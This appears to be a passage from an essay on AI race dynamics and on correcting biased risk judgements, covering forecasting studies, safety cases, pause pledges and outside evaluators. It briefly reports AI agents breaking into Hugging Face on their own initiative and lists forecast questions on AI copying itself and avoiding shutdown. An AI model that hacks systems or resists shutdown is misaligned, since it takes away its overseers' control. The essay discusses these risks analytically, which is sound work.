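In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) dropped the assumption of a single choice. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without government enforcement. At intermediate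 risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so a firm's expectations about its rival can determine which occurs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), pausing can likewise be rational for both of two countries with nearly equal capabilities.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The earlier model found ignorance safer, but its teams could use information only to decide how much to cut corners on safety. Here, firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks an understanding to hold back.

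Both models assume that firms know how dangerous their technology is. A firm that underestimates the risk may race when a better-informed one would have held back.

A firm can also misjudge its rival. In the 2013 model with two teams, μ = 1 and no enmity, neither team cares who succeeds. If each knows this about the other, both choose full safety. But if each wrongly believes the other will choose a safety level of only 0.5, each wants to win for the world's sake, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.83. This mistake leaves two well-meaning teams running a risk of disaster of about 17%.

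### Gaps that were not there

People have started or sped up arms races because of such mistakes. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He also thought he had underestimated how likely the United States was to use the weapon offensively.

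In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The American air force, which would operate any new missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet force had only 10–25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

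The missile gap shows how a rival's boasts and a military service's interest in a larger budget can support the same false belief. It doesn't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets had already tested one that August.

The comparison with AI is also weak in several ways. Satellites could photograph missile launchers, but they can't photograph what an unreleased AI model can do. Anyone can test a rival's released models, though, which Americans could not do with Soviet missiles. Unnecessary missiles mostly wasted money, though the arms race also made war more dangerous. An AI system built in a hurry, however, might escape its developer's control. A small lead in missiles mattered little once both sides could retaliate, but a small lead in AI could grow if AI speeds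 up AI research. Underestimating a rival might then be more harmful than it was during the arms race.

Even a correct judgement about a rival may become outdated. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues against relying on Chinese leaders' disbelief in AGI, because a breakthrough in any American laboratory would be unlikely to stay secret for years and could change their minds.

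## Which corrections work

Satellite photographs corrected what American officials believed about Soviet missiles, but the risk from superintelligence can't be observed directly. To judge it better, people have to change how they reason or let someone else check their reasoning. Psychologists have tested some of the usual advice on reasoning and found that part of it doesn't help.

### Considering the opposite

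*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that getting people to consider the opposite corrected their judgement more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Its two experiments tested how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality.

For evidence on social issues, this meant asking whether one would have rated a study as highly if it had found the opposite. An engineer at an AI company can ask the same about a safety test. If she accepted a pass on the first attempt but would have repeated the test after a failure, she should repeat it now. This question resembles the reversal test but applies to evidence instead of policies.

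Listing counterarguments can also help experts resist anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts drifted less towards a number when they listed arguments against it. Someone who has just read *AI 2027* could therefore list reasons why 2027 may be the wrong year before making her own forecast.

The mock lawsuit about the injured motorcyclist gave people a stake in the answer, unlike those two experiments. Babcock and Loewenstein's review describes three attempts to narrow the gap between the two sides' predictions. Neither telling students about the bias nor having them write an essay arguing their opponent's case narrowed it, and the essay may have widened it slightly. But when students listed the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was under $5,000, compared with about $22,000 without the exercise. With the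 exercise, 4% of pairs failed to settle instead of 35%.

The failure of the essays is surprising because many people recommend arguing the other side. One online debater recalled swapping positions for a week with a religious opponent. Two weeks later, the opponent told him he had become an agnostic atheist, but they had already been arguing for months, so the swap may not have been the cause. The lawsuit experiments suggest that a company's head of safety would do better to list the ways her own argument for a release could fail than to write a speech for a campaigner against it. However, the students in those experiments had only just taken their sides, and listing weaknesses may help less when someone has defended a position for ten years.

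### Practice and its limits

In calibration training, people give probabilities for many questions, see the answers and learn whether they are too sure of themselves. In the geopolitical forecasting tournaments Tetlock helped run, about an hour of training in probability and common biases improved Brier scores by 6–11%. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who would have scored 0.20 without training might score 0.18 or 0.19 with it.

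Training can also correct people who are too cautious. One Metaculus user found after a few months that he needed to be slightly more confident. General advice to doubt himself would have made his forecasts worse.

It is much less clear that the gains carry over to questions without feedback. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) notes that most evidence on this kind of forecasting covers periods of up to two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Another study found that experts could beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, but were much less accurate than over short periods. Training might therefore improve forecasts of next year's test scores, but nobody can show that it improves estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, because there are no results to compare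 them with.

Where feedback is missing, forecasters can at least make their estimates easier to use. For example, they can give two figures, one based only on their own evidence and one that also takes other people's views into account. The three experts whose forecasts converged on 11, 12 and 13 years could also report their original forecasts of 6, 12 and 18. An official would then see how uncertain the date was and would be less likely to count shared opinions twice.

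Forecasters should write down their own figures before they talk, because someone who has already moved towards the others may not remember exactly where she started. But having figures from before and after the discussion doesn't make either more accurate, and a bias that all the forecasters share will affect both.

### Eight weeks with the other side

If people disagree because they have never properly heard the other side, bringing them together should help. Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

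The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

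The two groups debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Their views hardly moved. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the estimates would have changed without the project.

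Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. By the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments much as that group did. A few participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and being able to summarise an argument may not be the same as understanding why others find it convincing. Still, better explanations probably won't do much to help a company win over its critics, or to help the critics win over the company.

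The project did show more precisely what the two groups disagreed about. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population.

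They also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted examples of AI systems doing dangerous things. Such differences go beyond AI, which may be why eight weeks of discussion about AI didn't remove them.

The disagreement may also matter less for policy than one would expect from the figures. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

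### Questions that could settle something

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates of the long-term risk. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of them.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance, according to sceptics | Chance, according to the concerned | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
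|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The computing power needed for the best results in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | 0.3% | 32% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
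| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |

The question about METR did most to bring the two sides together, but it would not do much. One typical pair consisted of a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become more worried and the sceptic would barely move. If METR had not found them by the deadline, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Between them, the pair gave such a finding a chance of about 22%, so the gap they should expect is

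0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is only about one point less than before. The question would reduce the disagreement by about 5% on the logarithmic measure Rosenberg and colleagues used.

Part of the reason is that people who are very sure of an answer expect to learn little from the next few years. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't also think it likely that a discovery will soon raise her estimate to 10%, because her estimate today would then have to be higher.

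Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would shift their views most if superforecasters changed their minds, and the concerned would shift most if alignment researchers did. They may be deferring to people they trust, or they may assume that those people would change their minds only if they had learned something important. If so, new evidence may spread faster when a respected member of the doubting group examines it first.

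Nearly all the questions run until about 2030, so it is too early to count any of them as a "no". Events in 2026 bear on two of them. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, and if mathematicians confirm the solution, the question about famous problems should resolve as "yes". The sceptics had thought a "yes" twice as likely as the concerned group did, but neither group expected it to make them much more worried, so it may do little to settle their dispute about extinction.

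The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. The question about shutdowns lists hacking by an AI system on its own initiative as power-seeking behaviour, and OpenAI paused training after its agents broke in. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous could count the pause as an attempt to disable the system, while a sceptic could reply that the question didn't mean pausing a training run. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw this problem, noting that people who think AI is safe tend to imagine harmless ways in which a question could technically resolve as "yes". The break-in doesn't settle the question about METR either, because a "yes" requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

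### Declaring an interest

Institutions most often deal with bias by disclosing people's interests. Transformer, for example, tells readers who funds it. Disclosure can make advice worse, even though it takes little effort and seems obviously helpful.

In 2005 Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when people knew about this incentive than when they didn't, perhaps because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned, or because they expected people to discount their advice. People did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

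Something similar could happen with the shareholder who vouches for a new AI model. In the earlier example, she called an unsafe model safe 50% of the time, so her verdict of "safe" raised a listener's confidence from 50% to about 66%. Suppose that declaring her shares makes her feel free to be more enthusiastic, and she now calls an unsafe model safe 70% of the time. Her verdict then has a Bayes factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.36, which justifies a confidence of about 58%. A listener who still assumes the 50% rate will be 66% confident and will think they have corrected for her bias.

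The advisers in the experiment were strangers to the people they advised, whereas AI researchers have reputations to protect, so the effect may be weaker among experts who advise the same people repeatedly. Disclosure also helps a listener who can act on it, for example by asking a second expert who owns no shares. But when experts can reduce their conflict of interest, as Carlsmith planned to do, listeners don't have to guess how much to discount their advice.

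### Paying someone to find the flaws

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The company that wants to release the system usually writes the safety case, so the people with the most to gain from a favourable conclusion also choose the evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, say that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They recommend giving outsiders the explicit task of finding flaws in the argument.

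They also show why the flaws matter so much. They took a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, made up of seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, one needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, because

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If a developer is 95% sure of each of seven components, its confidence in the whole should be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. A complete safety case has many more components. The calculation assumes that the components are independent, and separate lines of argument for the same claim could raise the result. But if a team is slightly overconfident about every component, those errors can compound into a large overestimate for the whole.

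Engineering standards for cars and aircraft specify how much checking a given level of danger requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have checked enough. A team close to a launch date will be tempted to decide early that it has.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that AI models could replace a panel of experts in estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Anyone could then repeat the exercise and get a similar answer. But consistent answers can still be biased. If the models all learned from the same sources, they may share a mistake that repeating the exercise would not reveal.

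Their paper proposes outside challenge but doesn't test whether challengers would catch errors that developers miss. The best evidence for outside challenge comes from Dawson's card puzzle, where people who wanted a rule to be false were better at searching for evidence against it. This suggests choosing challengers who would be pleased to find a flaw, and perhaps paying them for each serious flaw they find.

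The challengers shouldn't decide whether to release the system, though, because having to argue for a side can bias them too, as it did Little and Nunnari's participants. Someone who has argued for neither side is better placed to judge whether a flaw matters.

### Promises made in advance

A company can also try to bind itself before it knows what it stands to lose, by writing down which test results would make it stop. Its staff will then have less room to explain away a bad result when a valuable launch is at stake.

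Anthropic's safety policy, first published in September 2023, was a prominent attempt to do this. It included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe.

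Critics saw this as proof that companies break voluntary promises when keeping them is against their interests. Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. One critic had earlier accused Anthropic of quietly weakening other parts of the policy, including a commitment to plan for a pause. The critic also complained that the company had never explained what evidence would convince it that alignment was too hard for it to continue.

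Anthropic's argument could be right even though it was convenient. In the earlier example of a careful company with a 20% risk and a rival with a 30% risk, handing the lead to the rival would make the world less safe. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too and anyone could have foreseen that they might not stop. To justify the change, the company needs to point to something it has learned since, such as that its rivals were less careful or closer behind than it had expected, or that governments were less willing to act.

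The episode also shows why promises should be written down clearly. According to the same critic, two early investors came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Some employees later said that this had been a strategic priority at the time, but never an explicit commitment. When a promise isn't written down, the person who made it can sincerely remember a weaker version. The pause pledge was in writing, so everyone could see when it was dropped.

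A pledge that a company can change without anyone else's consent protects it from small temptations but not from large ones. The company could strengthen the pledge by listing in advance the developments that would justify changing it, or by applying changes only to models it has not yet started to train. A law would be even harder to escape, but also harder to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

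Individuals can use the same method. The critic urged Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Someone who writes "I will resign if the company releases a model that fails this test" may still change her mind when it happens, but she will at least notice the change.

### Evaluators inside the company

Disclosure and safety cases leave outsiders relying on what a company chooses to show them. The outside evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit in September 2026 address this weakness because they can see the company's records.

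Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. METR's findings from eleven weeks of access there changed several forecasters' minds. Eight weeks of argument between the sceptics and the concerned had changed their minds far less, perhaps because they mostly exchanged reasons, while METR offered new evidence. The forecasters were also already inclined to trust METR, and the speed of research is much easier to measure than the risk of extinction.

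The study was also limited because Anthropic removed most of METR's most useful evidence before publication, so readers have to take the conclusion partly on trust. A company may have good reasons, such as security, to keep some details secret. A second group of evaluators could reduce the need for trust by reviewing the deleted material and saying publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

Evaluators may also come to think like the staff, because they will eat lunch with them, learn their secrets and perhaps hope to work there one day. If an evaluator becomes less worried after six months inside the company, she may have learned something reassuring or absorbed her colleagues' views.

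A simple experiment could help to tell these apart. Suppose 20 qualified evaluators write down their estimates of the risk, averaging 15%, and a lottery decides which ten work inside the company first. If after six months the inside group averages 10% and the outside group still averages 15%, working inside has probably lowered the estimates by about 5 points. The organisers could then show the outside group the same evidence without the social contact with staff. If that group also moved to 10%, the evidence would be the likelier cause. If it stayed at 15%, the effect of social contact would need investigating.
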